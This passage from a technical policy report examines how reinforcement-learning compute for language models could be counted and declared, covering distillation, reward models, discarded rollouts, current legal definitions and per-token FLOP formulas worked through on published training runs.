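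Cursor built a later model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot (0.85 ÷ 0.15).

RL alone probably took less than 5.7 times as much, because the "additional training" presumably also includes continued pretraining. Cursor's recipe for the preceding model, Composer 2, began with such a stage, which is next-token prediction on further text, mostly code. If continued pretraining took half of the added compute, RL would account for about 43% of the total, and if it took a tenth, about 77%. The published percentage is consistent with both splits, which could produce quite different models.

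A declaration that covered only the base model would give the same compute figure for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, because both are built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Yet Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the harder tasks in Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2.

The ratio can be high even with a modest amount of RL if the base model took little compute to train. Cursor gives no FLOP figure. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. If pretraining uses most of that compute, RL's share could fall even as the amount of RL grows.

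RL accounted for 7.9% of GPU-hours for the fully open Olmo 3, still far from these ratios. The model's original report did not give this figure. In it, Ettinger and colleagues reported calendar time, which they considered more representative than a single dollar figure, and put post-training at about nine days for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL together. They did not state the number of processors, so the nine days give little indication of compute. Readers could separate RL from the other stages once Morrison and colleagues published GPU-hours for each one. The institute evidently had the records, and other developers need similar ones to run their clusters.

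### Reports that divide compute by purpose

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its compute use, but it groups them by the purpose of the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July. Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-led research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led research's share of all R&D compute. Neither outlet mentions a division between pretraining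 and RL.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers its 6% safety figure a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers. Anthropic also calls the measurements a prototype and plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes more detailed reporting, but its categories would make RL compute harder to identify. AI companies would log and classify every job on their processors and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Pretraining runs, RL runs and experiments would all count as research that improves capabilities. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, 19% for serving customers, and the rest for safeguards, other research and idle capacity.

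Dean and Larsen classify rollouts in the company's logs as internal inference, along with evaluations and employees' coding agents. Jobs that update the model would count as research and development. One RL run would therefore be split between two categories, and neither category's total would give the run's compute. The logs would still contain much of what a declaration needs, since each entry records GPU-hours and processor type. Inference entries also record the model and tokens, and research entries record the code and datasets.

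Grouping compute by purpose is sensible given the aims of these reports. Anthropic wants the public to see how fast AI development is moving, and Dean and Larsen want to verify that companies have slowed down. Both look at a whole company over a week or two. But someone estimating a particular model's capability needs the total compute used to train that model, however many months that took.

### Whether RL caught up with the largest training runs

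In May 2025, Epoch AI said that RL compute could catch up with the total compute used in the largest training runs within about a year. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold in roughly four months, while the total compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Because RL compute is part of the total, its growth would have to slow to about the same rate as the total's once it caught up.

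Epoch AI's rough date of 2026 follows from its figures. If RL compute was 6 × 10^23 FLOP when R1 came out in January 2025, and the largest runs used 10^26, RL had to make up a factor of about 170. With RL compute growing tenfold every three to five months and the largest runs growing fourfold a year, RL would catch up in eight to fifteen months. Starting from 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling implied by R1-Zero's settings, it would take eleven to twenty months. The prediction therefore depends mainly on the growth rate, which came from a single pair of models, and little on whether Erdil overestimated R1's compute.

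The forecast did well when judged by the ratio of RL to pretraining compute within one model. Two months later, xAI claimed to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and by February 2026 Cursor claimed to have used more for RL. The SemiAnalysis estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also support the forecast, although they do not concern single models.

Epoch AI's actual prediction was harder to meet, because it compared RL with the largest training runs anywhere. Grok 4 is the model most likely to have met it. xAI described the pretraining of the previous model, Grok 3, as unprecedented in scale, so an equal amount of RL compute would have been at or near the frontier. Cursor's models are weaker evidence, because the pretraining of an open model that used less compute is much easier to match.

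Anthropic's models seem to be evidence against the forecast. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would have approached 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. By McCandlish's bound, most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same bound to Kaplan. If the bound covers all stages of training, RL for those models also used less than 10^26 FLOP, though it could still have used more compute than their pretraining.

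It is unclear whether the bound covers all stages. McCandlish spoke of the compute used in training a model. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan said that large amounts of compute still go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and contrasted these with the total FLOP of a single training run. These remarks could mean that RL is part of the run, in which case the bound includes it, or that RL is a separate use of compute, in which case the bound does not limit how much Anthropic used for it.

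The forecast also assumed that frontier companies would keep enlarging their training runs. Kaplan thinks that may no longer be necessary, because algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. If so, RL could come to dominate the training of leading models without reaching the size Epoch AI expected.

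## Deciding what belongs in the post-training total

McCandlish's bound of 10^26 FLOP is hard to interpret because he did not define which computation it covers. Any declaration can have the same problem. Nobody disputes that a developer should count the operations that update the finished model's parameters. But post-training also uses models that write training data, models that grade answers, and runs whose results the developer throws away.

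What to count depends on the purpose of the figure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to stop developers from hiding compute from regulators, so they would count almost everything a project uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research service, proposes a narrower test. A developer would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

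Someone predicting capability needs to know about everything that shaped the parameters, but a single sum would hide too much. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, and that reasoning training is the main example. For several doubtful items, it is best to report the compute on a separate line.

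### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters directly, so it meets any test for inclusion. The argument for leaving it out is that it uses little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 1% of pretraining compute, though the estimate relies on a guessed batch size. Under the paper's proposal, developers could skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them.

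That allowance is sensible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, since a 20% error seldom matters there, but it is much too large for predicting capability. Erdil estimates that RL made up about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's total, so under it DeepSeek could have omitted from the reported figure the stage that made R1 a reasoning model.

Small amounts of fine-tuning can matter too. The same study cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Developers should include even small amounts of fine-tuning in the post-training total, and report them separately from RL so that readers can see which the model had.

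### Synthetic data from the developer's own models

Developers often train a new model on text written by their existing models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute under the EU's AI Act, and they include the compute used to generate any synthetic data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

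*Training Compute Thresholds* would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data when other models could reuse that data. Any model can train on a finished collection of synthetic text, just as it can on a collection of books, and an auditor may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. The paper acknowledges that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

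The Commission's approach is better for prediction because a model can benefit from the RL that trained an earlier model, even if it has had no RL itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how this can happen. A developer can have a reasoning model produce many proofs and programs, keep the correct ones, and add them to the pretraining data of its next base model.

The compute used to generate data is a weak guide to the data's value, because a small model can produce a lot of poor text with little compute. A declaration should therefore list this compute on its own line and name the model that generated the text. If several models were trained on the same data, each declaration should include the full generation compute and mark it as shared, since each model benefited from all of the data.

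Purchased data needs the same treatment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the concern that a company under a compute limit could have an outside firm generate synthetic data or RL rollouts and send back the filtered results. Casper and colleagues would count such purchases, using market prices to estimate the compute when the supplier does not disclose it.

They would exempt the compute used to produce free public resources, but suggest counting it for anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a partly finished model and then exclude the compute used to make it. The European Commission exempts the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data and sets no such time limit.

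### Teacher models in distillation

Distillation can make a model's reasoning ability almost unrelated to its own post-training compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, using 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for RL. It separately pretrains a smaller student with 50 billion active parameters, using 10^25 FLOP. The teacher writes 80 billion tokens of worked solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the best 20 billion.

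Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so writing the solutions takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning takes six per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Together, they bring the student's own post-training to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.4% of its pretraining compute and about 1/800 of the teacher's RL compute. The student might still come close to the teacher on problems like those in the data.

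The student's figures depend heavily on how much of the teacher's compute the developer includes.

| What the developer counts | Post-training (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6 × 10^21 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and generation | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| The above and the teacher's RL | 3.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| The above and the teacher's pretraining | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

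Either of the first two methods would lead a reader to expect a model with hardly any reasoning training. The last gives the student a larger total than the teacher's own 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reader would expect the student to be stronger than the teacher, though it probably isn't.

The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute that trained a teacher, so under its guidelines the student would have the figures in the second row. By contrast, New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature dropped that provision when it amended the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

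Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model. They consider DeepSeek-V3's published cost misleading because it omits the training of R1, which served as V3's teacher. Their argument is strong as a warning about loopholes, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding all of R1's training to V3's would count the same pretraining twice.

Sometimes the developer cannot know how much compute was used to train the teacher model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Anthropic does not publish RL compute for individual models, so MiniMax could at best have estimated it.

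The most useful rule is to keep the teacher's training out of the student's total and describe it in a separate entry. The entry should name the teacher, give the number of tokens the student learned from, and state the teacher's pretraining and RL compute or say that the developer does not know them. A reader can then use the teacher's test results as a rough upper limit on the student's performance on tasks the data cover, unless the student also had substantial RL.

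### Reward models and AI graders

Scoring belongs in RL compute because the model can't learn from a rollout that has no score. Whether to count the compute that trained the scorer is less clear. The European Commission exempts the training of reward models and of value functions, which are networks that estimate how well an unfinished answer is likely to turn out. It doesn't state its reasoning, but one argument for the exemption is that a developer can reuse a reward model for many language models.

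Value functions are a harder case because a developer normally trains them alongside the language model, on that model's own rollouts. *Training Compute Thresholds* would count only the compute used to run a frozen helper model, but for a helper that improves together with the main model, it would count training compute as well. Value functions seem to belong to the second group.

The compute used by supporting models can be negligible. In the preference training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute, the trained model and a frozen reference copy together used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. But an AI grader that writes out its reasoning about every rollout could use as much compute as the model it grades. If the grader is also more capable than that model, training transfers some of the grader's judgement to it, much as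 distillation from a teacher model does.

A developer should count all scoring as RL compute, along with the training of any network updated during the run. If a reward model or grader existed before the run, the developer should name it and leave out its earlier training.

### Discarded rollouts

RL runs produce many rollouts that never change a parameter. Some come from groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and the developer may drop others because they ran too long or came from an outdated copy of the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* excludes outputs that are never used to compute a gradient, which is used to adjust the parameters. Read literally, this rule would remove discarded rollouts from the total.

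The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only training would miss 99.8% of the compute. The study includes self-play because the generated moves feed directly into parameter updates and depend on the program's state at the time. Discarded rollouts also depend on the model's state at the time, but they don't feed directly into parameter updates.

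A drawback of counting discarded rollouts is that wasted compute raises the total just as useful compute does. Suppose two developers each train on a million rollouts of the same length and quality. One generated 1.1 million to get them, while the other chose its problems badly and generated 2 million. The second would report about 80% more generation compute for the same amount of learning.

Developers often have to discard rollouts to get better training data. A developer that keeps the most informative tenth of its rollouts has to generate the other nine-tenths to find them, which is why the European Commission counts all 100 samples in its example. It is better to count every rollout the run generated and also state what share the developer trained on, so that readers can judge how selective or wasteful the run was.

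### Abandoned runs and experiments

Developers also discard entire runs, which use far more compute. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The MiniMax and Z.ai totals come from documents the companies filed before their January 2026 stock-market listings.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
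|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

If each company added all its R&D compute to its declared training compute, OpenAI's figure would grow about tenfold and MiniMax's a little over fourfold. This difference would be little help in comparing their models. MiniMax's figure would grow less because training makes up a larger share of its R&D compute, and much of that higher share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounted for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

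The percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP could be quite different. Experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. The estimates also depend on the utilisation assumed for RL, which Denain and Wu put at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. Some of the remaining spending went on synthetic data, which a declaration should include if the released model trained on it.

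Casper and colleagues would count experiments because developers repeatedly train, test and retrain until they have a model they want, and because an exemption would encourage them to label more of their work as experimental. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* leaving out discarded branches on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The European Commission similarly exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans".

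Exempting experiments is right when the total is used to estimate one model's capability. A company that reads about a successful method can use it without repeating the original experiments, and could end up with the same model as the company that discovered it. Counting experiments would give the two models very different totals. A company-wide R&D figure is still useful for forecasting what the company will build next, so it could appear as a note outside the training total.

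If a developer completes eight full-size RL runs and releases the best, the other seven improved the result even though they contributed nothing to the released model's parameters. The declaration should count the released run and state that it was the best of eight. Similarly, if a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the failed run's steps after that copy are abandoned work. But if the developer trains the final model on rollouts from a failed run, the compute that produced them counts as synthetic-data compute.

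### Specialist runs combined into one model

Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train a specialist for each domain and then combine what the specialists learned. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, trains four specialists from it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of RL each, and then averages their parameters to make the model it releases.

For merged models, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting the shared base model once and adding every specialist's RL run. For the four specialists, this gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 2 × 10^25 is RL. Adding up their full training would give 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP because it counts the base four times, while taking only the largest specialist would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP because it ignores three of the RL runs. The paper warns that merging usually adds less capability than one would expect from the extra compute.

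Under the European Commission's guidelines, averaging the four specialists' parameters would bring their training into the total. The developer could instead have the specialists write answers and train the final model on them. The exemption for distillation would then apparently remove all 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL from the total and leave only the compute used to write the answers. The developer could therefore declare very different totals for two nearly identical models.

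To close that gap, a developer should count the RL compute of every specialist trained from the same base model as the final model, regardless of how the specialists were combined. This rule would also add the R1 models' RL compute to DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training without counting V3's pretraining twice. The compute for a teacher built on a different base model, like the teacher in the worked example, would stay in its separate entry.

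The declaration should also list the specialists' RL compute by domain. Four runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each in a different subject, would probably produce a broader model, but one weaker in mathematics, than a single run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on mathematics alone.

### Next-token training inside the RL stage

Developers sometimes mix ordinary text prediction into RL. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using pretraining text in some updates to keep the model from losing general skills. Counting the whole stage as RL could let a developer move a large amount of pretraining into its "RL stage" and appear to have done far more RL than it had, though one could argue for it because the two kinds of update share a run and a developer may not log them separately. Cursor's 85% figure already combines pretraining and RL.

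It is better to classify compute by what the model learns from. Updates that teach the model to predict existing text count as pretraining or fine-tuning, whenever they happen, while updates based on scores for the model's own answers count as RL.

Fine-tuning is difficult to classify when a developer generates answers with the current model and trains it on the successful ones. The update is next-token prediction, but the model learns to produce its own high-scoring answers more often, so this is effectively reinforcement learning (RL). It also meets the condition in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the inputs depend on the model's current state. Fine-tuning should count as RL when the model trains on its own scored answers, and as distillation when another model wrote them.

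### Reinforcement learning after release

Companies often update a model after release without changing its name. Counting the RL in these updates can be impractical because a developer may maintain many versions at once. The Frontier Model Forum suggests reporting only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information.

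However, repeated small updates can add up to a big change. Suppose a model has 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of RL at release, and the developer adds 10^24 FLOP of RL every month. After a year, its RL compute is 3.4 times what it was at release, but its total training compute has risen by only 22%.

A declaration should therefore apply to a dated version and include all RL up to that date. To limit paperwork, a developer could issue a new declaration only when cumulative RL has doubled since the last one. In this example, the first update would come after five months. If another company does the extra training, it should report its own RL and name the model it started from. Readers of Cursor's figures, for example, need to be able to identify the starting model.

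### How existing definitions treat reinforcement learning

Current legal definitions generally count RL compute, but as part of a single total. California's SB 53, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both mention RL explicitly, while the European Commission's guidelines include it through a general rule. The Frontier Model Forum's brief does not mention RL.

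| Text | Operative words | Is RL counted? | Is it separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" | Yes, by name | No |
| RAISE Act | "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Yes, by name | No |
| European Commission guidelines | "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" | Yes, by implication | No |
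| Frontier Model Forum brief | "total number of operations" | Probably | No |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise reads SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations as covering pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. Neither American law's definition requires a breakdown by stage. The New York State Legislature also lists what a developer must publish with a new frontier model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses, but training compute is not on the list. A reader may learn that a model is above the threshold, but not how far above it is or how much of the total was RL.

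The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra obligations. Before the European Commission published its guidelines, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the Act's wording about cumulative compute would cover the source of reasoning models' capabilities unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly. The guidelines largely remove that doubt for training. RL updates parameters and improves capability, so it falls within the general rule, and the exemption for reward models would make little sense if RL itself did not count.

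The guidelines are less clear about rollouts for smaller models. When a provider assesses whether a model passes the 10^25 threshold, it uses cumulative compute. For other models, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and a provider could argue that this excludes generating rollouts. The guidelines also accept any estimate within 30% of the reported total. For a model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 10^25 FLOP of RL, that margin is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute used for RL.

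Lawmakers have occasionally measured post-training separately when it modifies an existing model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a State Assembly analysis. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a comparable EU rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company cannot estimate that model's training compute, the company takes on its own obligations once the modification uses a third of 10^25 FLOP. An outside company that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of RL would exceed that limit, whereas the original developer would add the same amount to its total.

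## Counting the operations in a reinforcement learning run

A developer can calculate pretraining compute with one multiplication, because every token goes through the model once in each direction. During RL, the model generates a token, may process it again to calculate probabilities, and may then train on it once, several times or not at all, so the number of steps and rollouts is not enough to calculate RL compute.

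### What happens to each token

A model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP for the forward pass that generates a token. Processing a prompt token takes the same number of operations, so prompts also add to the count.

Training on the token takes 6N operations, as in pretraining. Another forward pass takes 2N and a backward pass takes 4N. The backward pass takes twice as much because it does two calculations the size of a forward pass, one for how the error depends on each layer's inputs and one for how it depends on each layer's parameters.

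Many developers also run each finished rollout through a model once or twice between generation and training. The RL algorithm compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. The generation software has already calculated that old probability. However, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) explains that generation and training software produce slightly different values, and that RL is highly sensitive to the mismatch. A developer can remove the mismatch by recalculating the old probabilities with the training software, which takes another 2N operations per token. If the algorithm penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, the copy must also process each token, which takes 2N more.

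The pass for old probabilities is unnecessary if the developer makes only one update per batch of rollouts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the update's own forward pass then gives the same values. With several updates per batch, the parameters have changed by the second update, so the developer must record the old probabilities beforehand.

| Operation | FLOP per token | Tokens it applies to |
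|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2N | All tokens the model reads or writes |
| Recalculating old probabilities | 2N | Rollouts the developer reprocesses |
| Running the reference copy | 2N | Rollouts subject to a drift penalty |
| Updating the model | 6N per training pass | All tokens in the rollouts used for training |
| Running a grader with M active parameters | 2M | All tokens the grader reads or writes |

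Adding these up gives the compute for the run:

RL FLOP ≈ 2N × (tokens generated + tokens in extra passes) + 6N × tokens trained on × training passes + 2M × grader tokens

"Tokens generated" here includes every token the model reads while producing rollouts. A token that goes through both the old-probability pass and the reference copy counts twice under "tokens in extra passes".

A program that checks answers adds almost no compute, but a grader model can account for most of the total. Suppose a model with 14 billion active parameters trains once on everything it generates, with no extra passes. Generation and training together use 8 × 14 billion = 112 billion FLOP per token. A grader with 100 billion active parameters that reads each rollout once adds 200 billion FLOP per token, even if it outputs only a score.

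Some algorithms also train a value function. *Neural Thickets* (2026) adds 6N per token for a value function as large as the model.

### Why a multiplier is not enough

If the developer trains once on every generated token and uses no grader, the formula reduces to a single multiplier of 8N with no extra passes, 10N with one, or 12N with two. Research papers often report compute this way, but they differ in what they include in the multiplier.

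*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2N for generation and 6N for the update, for a total of 8N. *Neural Thickets* also uses 8N, but for the update and a reference copy, and does not count generation separately. The 10N total in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes a reference copy, whereas the 10N total in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) includes recalculating old probabilities. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only the 6N for the update, so it would report half as much compute as a paper using 12N for an identical run.

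*sGPO* (2026) lists operations that add up to 10N but uses a total of 12N, partly to allow for inefficient software. That allowance belongs in the utilisation figure, because an idle processor performs no operations. A developer that raised the multiplier and also assumed low utilisation would correct for the same inefficiency twice.

The formula in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) seems to contain a larger error. Its constants already cover the forward and backward passes, but it multiplies the result by four for training. As written, it gives about 24N operations per token, three times the 8N for generating a token and training on it once.

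Papers can also differ in which parameters they count in N. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* leaves out embedding parameters, which convert between tokens and the numbers the network works with. In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, these make up about 1.6 billion of roughly 14 billion parameters. Half of them are in a lookup table that involves no multiplication, so leaving out only that half is most accurate, but the difference is small.

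Counting rollouts would be even less accurate than counting tokens. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares RL with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters and needs no backward pass. Evolution strategies generated 90,000 rollouts and RL generated 19,200, yet RL used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations.

### When the model trains on only some of its tokens

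*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by counting the tokens a model processes during generation separately from the tokens it trains on. The two totals differ most obviously when the developer filters out groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails.

Khatri and colleagues distinguish two ways of filtering out groups whose rollouts all have identical rewards. A developer can drop these groups and train on a smaller batch, or keep generating new groups until the batch is full, as the RL algorithm DAPO does. The table shows the effect on a step of 512 prompts, assuming that half of all groups have identical rewards, rollouts are equally long and there are no extra passes.

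| Treatment of uninformative groups | Groups generated | Groups trained on | FLOP relative to keeping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 512 | 512 | 100% |
| Drop them | 512 | 256 | 62.5% |
| Replace them | 1,024 | 512 | 125% |

All three runs have the same nominal batch size, but replacing the groups takes twice as many operations as dropping them. Khatri and colleagues drop the groups. They also permanently remove any prompt the model has solved at least 90% of the time, which saves generation compute too.

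Prompts affect the operation count less in mathematics. The sixteen rollouts in a group share a prompt, so the generation software can process it once, while the update usually processes it with every rollout. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore counts only the model's own tokens for generation but includes the prompt for the update. Its totals for one run, 0.349 × 10^18 FLOP for generation and 1.072 × 10^18 for the update, imply that prompts were about 2% as long as the answers.

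The two totals can be much further apart when a model learns to act as an agent, working through a task over many turns and reading replies from tools or people. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a model with 8.19 billion parameters on customer-service tasks. It processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation but trained on only 0.108 billion:

generation: 2 × (8.19 × 10^9) × (2.49 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP

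training: 6 × (8.19 × 10^9) × (0.108 × 10^9) ≈ 0.5 × 10^19 FLOP

Generation took 89% of the 4.6 × 10^19 total FLOP. Multiplying the number of generated tokens by 8N would overstate the total by a factor of 3.5, and multiplying the number of trained tokens by 8N would understate it by a factor of 6.5.

Filtering accounts for at most a factor of 2.5 in this 23-fold difference in tokens, because at least 8 of the 20 groups in each batch survived the filter. Most of the rest probably comes from repeated input, because an agent receives the whole conversation again at every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens, the conversation is 10,000 tokens long, but the agent receives 105,000 tokens in total.

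Generation software can avoid most of this work by storing its intermediate results for the earlier text and processing only what is new. The number of operations depends on whether it does this, which a log that only adds up the length of every request will not show. A developer should count only the tokens that its processors worked through.

Tool output also counts toward the training total, at about 6N operations per token like the rest of the rollout. Developers normally don't train an agent to predict what a tool will return, but the tool's text still goes through the forward and backward passes as context for the agent's next action.

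Gill and colleagues used LoRA, which updates only a small set of parameters added to the model. The backward pass can then skip about half its work, so 4N would be a closer estimate than 6N of the operations for each trained token. Using 4N would lower the total by only about 4%, because training was a small part of it.

A bigger omission from the total is the compute used by GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI model that played the customer. Its size is not public. Gill and colleagues had a reasonable way to handle another model of unknown size, a text encoder that helped them stop rollouts once the outcome looked clear. They calculated the total once as if the encoder used no compute and once as if it were as large as the model they were training. A developer that relies on another company's grader could report a range in the same way, though a large commercial grader would need a higher upper estimate.

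Stopping rollouts early cut the compute by up to 47% with little change in performance. The number of batches, tasks and rollouts stayed the same, so an estimate based on those settings could have been almost twice the actual compute.

### Long rollouts and mixture-of-experts models

The figure of 2N leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to the ones before it. These grow with the length of the text. In a forward pass, a token with a given number of tokens before it requires about

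4 × layers × attention width × preceding tokens

FLOP for attention. The attention width is the number of attention heads, which are units that compare tokens in parallel, multiplied by the size of each head. Over a whole rollout, the average token has half the rollout before it. Dividing by 2N gives the addition to the count:

attention's extra share ≈ layers × attention width × rollout length ÷ N

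The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 40 layers and 40 heads for Qwen3-14B, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a head size of 128, so the attention width is 40 × 128 = 5,120. Attention adds about 6% to all other operations at 4,096 tokens, the length Alibaba used for most of Qwen3's pretraining, and 24% for a rollout of 16,384 tokens. Beyond about 68,000 tokens, attention takes more operations than everything else combined. Gill and colleagues note that agents' rollouts are often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens long.

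The backward pass grows in the same proportion, so the same share applies to training. Using the mean length understates attention compute when rollouts vary in length, because attention operations rise with the square of the length. For example, one rollout of 16,000 tokens and one of 2,000 need 60% more attention compute than two of 9,000.

A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N counts only those. Attention adds proportionally more compute in such a model because the saving applies to other parts of the network. At 16,384 tokens, attention adds about 57% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, more than twice what it adds for Qwen3-14B.

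### A published run, step by step

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, partly to test whether scores rise predictably with RL compute. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, and no response could exceed 16,384 tokens. These settings give an upper limit:

200 × 512 × 16 = 1,638,400 rollouts

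1,638,400 × 16,384 ≈ 2.7 × 10^10 tokens

8 × (14 × 10^9) × (2.7 × 10^10) ≈ 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP

Cheng and colleagues split each step's 512 prompts into minibatches of 128, so they updated the model four times per step. Each rollout appeared in only one minibatch, so this counts as one training pass, or 6N per token. Mistaking the four updates for four passes would give a total of 26N per token instead of 8N.

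Each step had four updates, so the old probabilities had to come from somewhere other than the update itself. If Cheng and colleagues recalculated them, the limit rises to 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and a reference copy would bring it to 4.5 × 10^21. Including attention and assuming every prompt had the maximum 2,048 tokens raises it to about 6.4 × 10^21.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that pretraining covered about 36 trillion tokens. At 6N per token, that comes to

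6 × (14 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

RL therefore added at most about 0.1% to the pretraining compute, or 0.2% on the most inclusive count. The parameter count cancels out of this ratio because the same model went through both stages. Outsiders could therefore calculate the ratio for a model of undisclosed size from only the token counts and the number of passes, provided that the compute for attention and graders was negligible.

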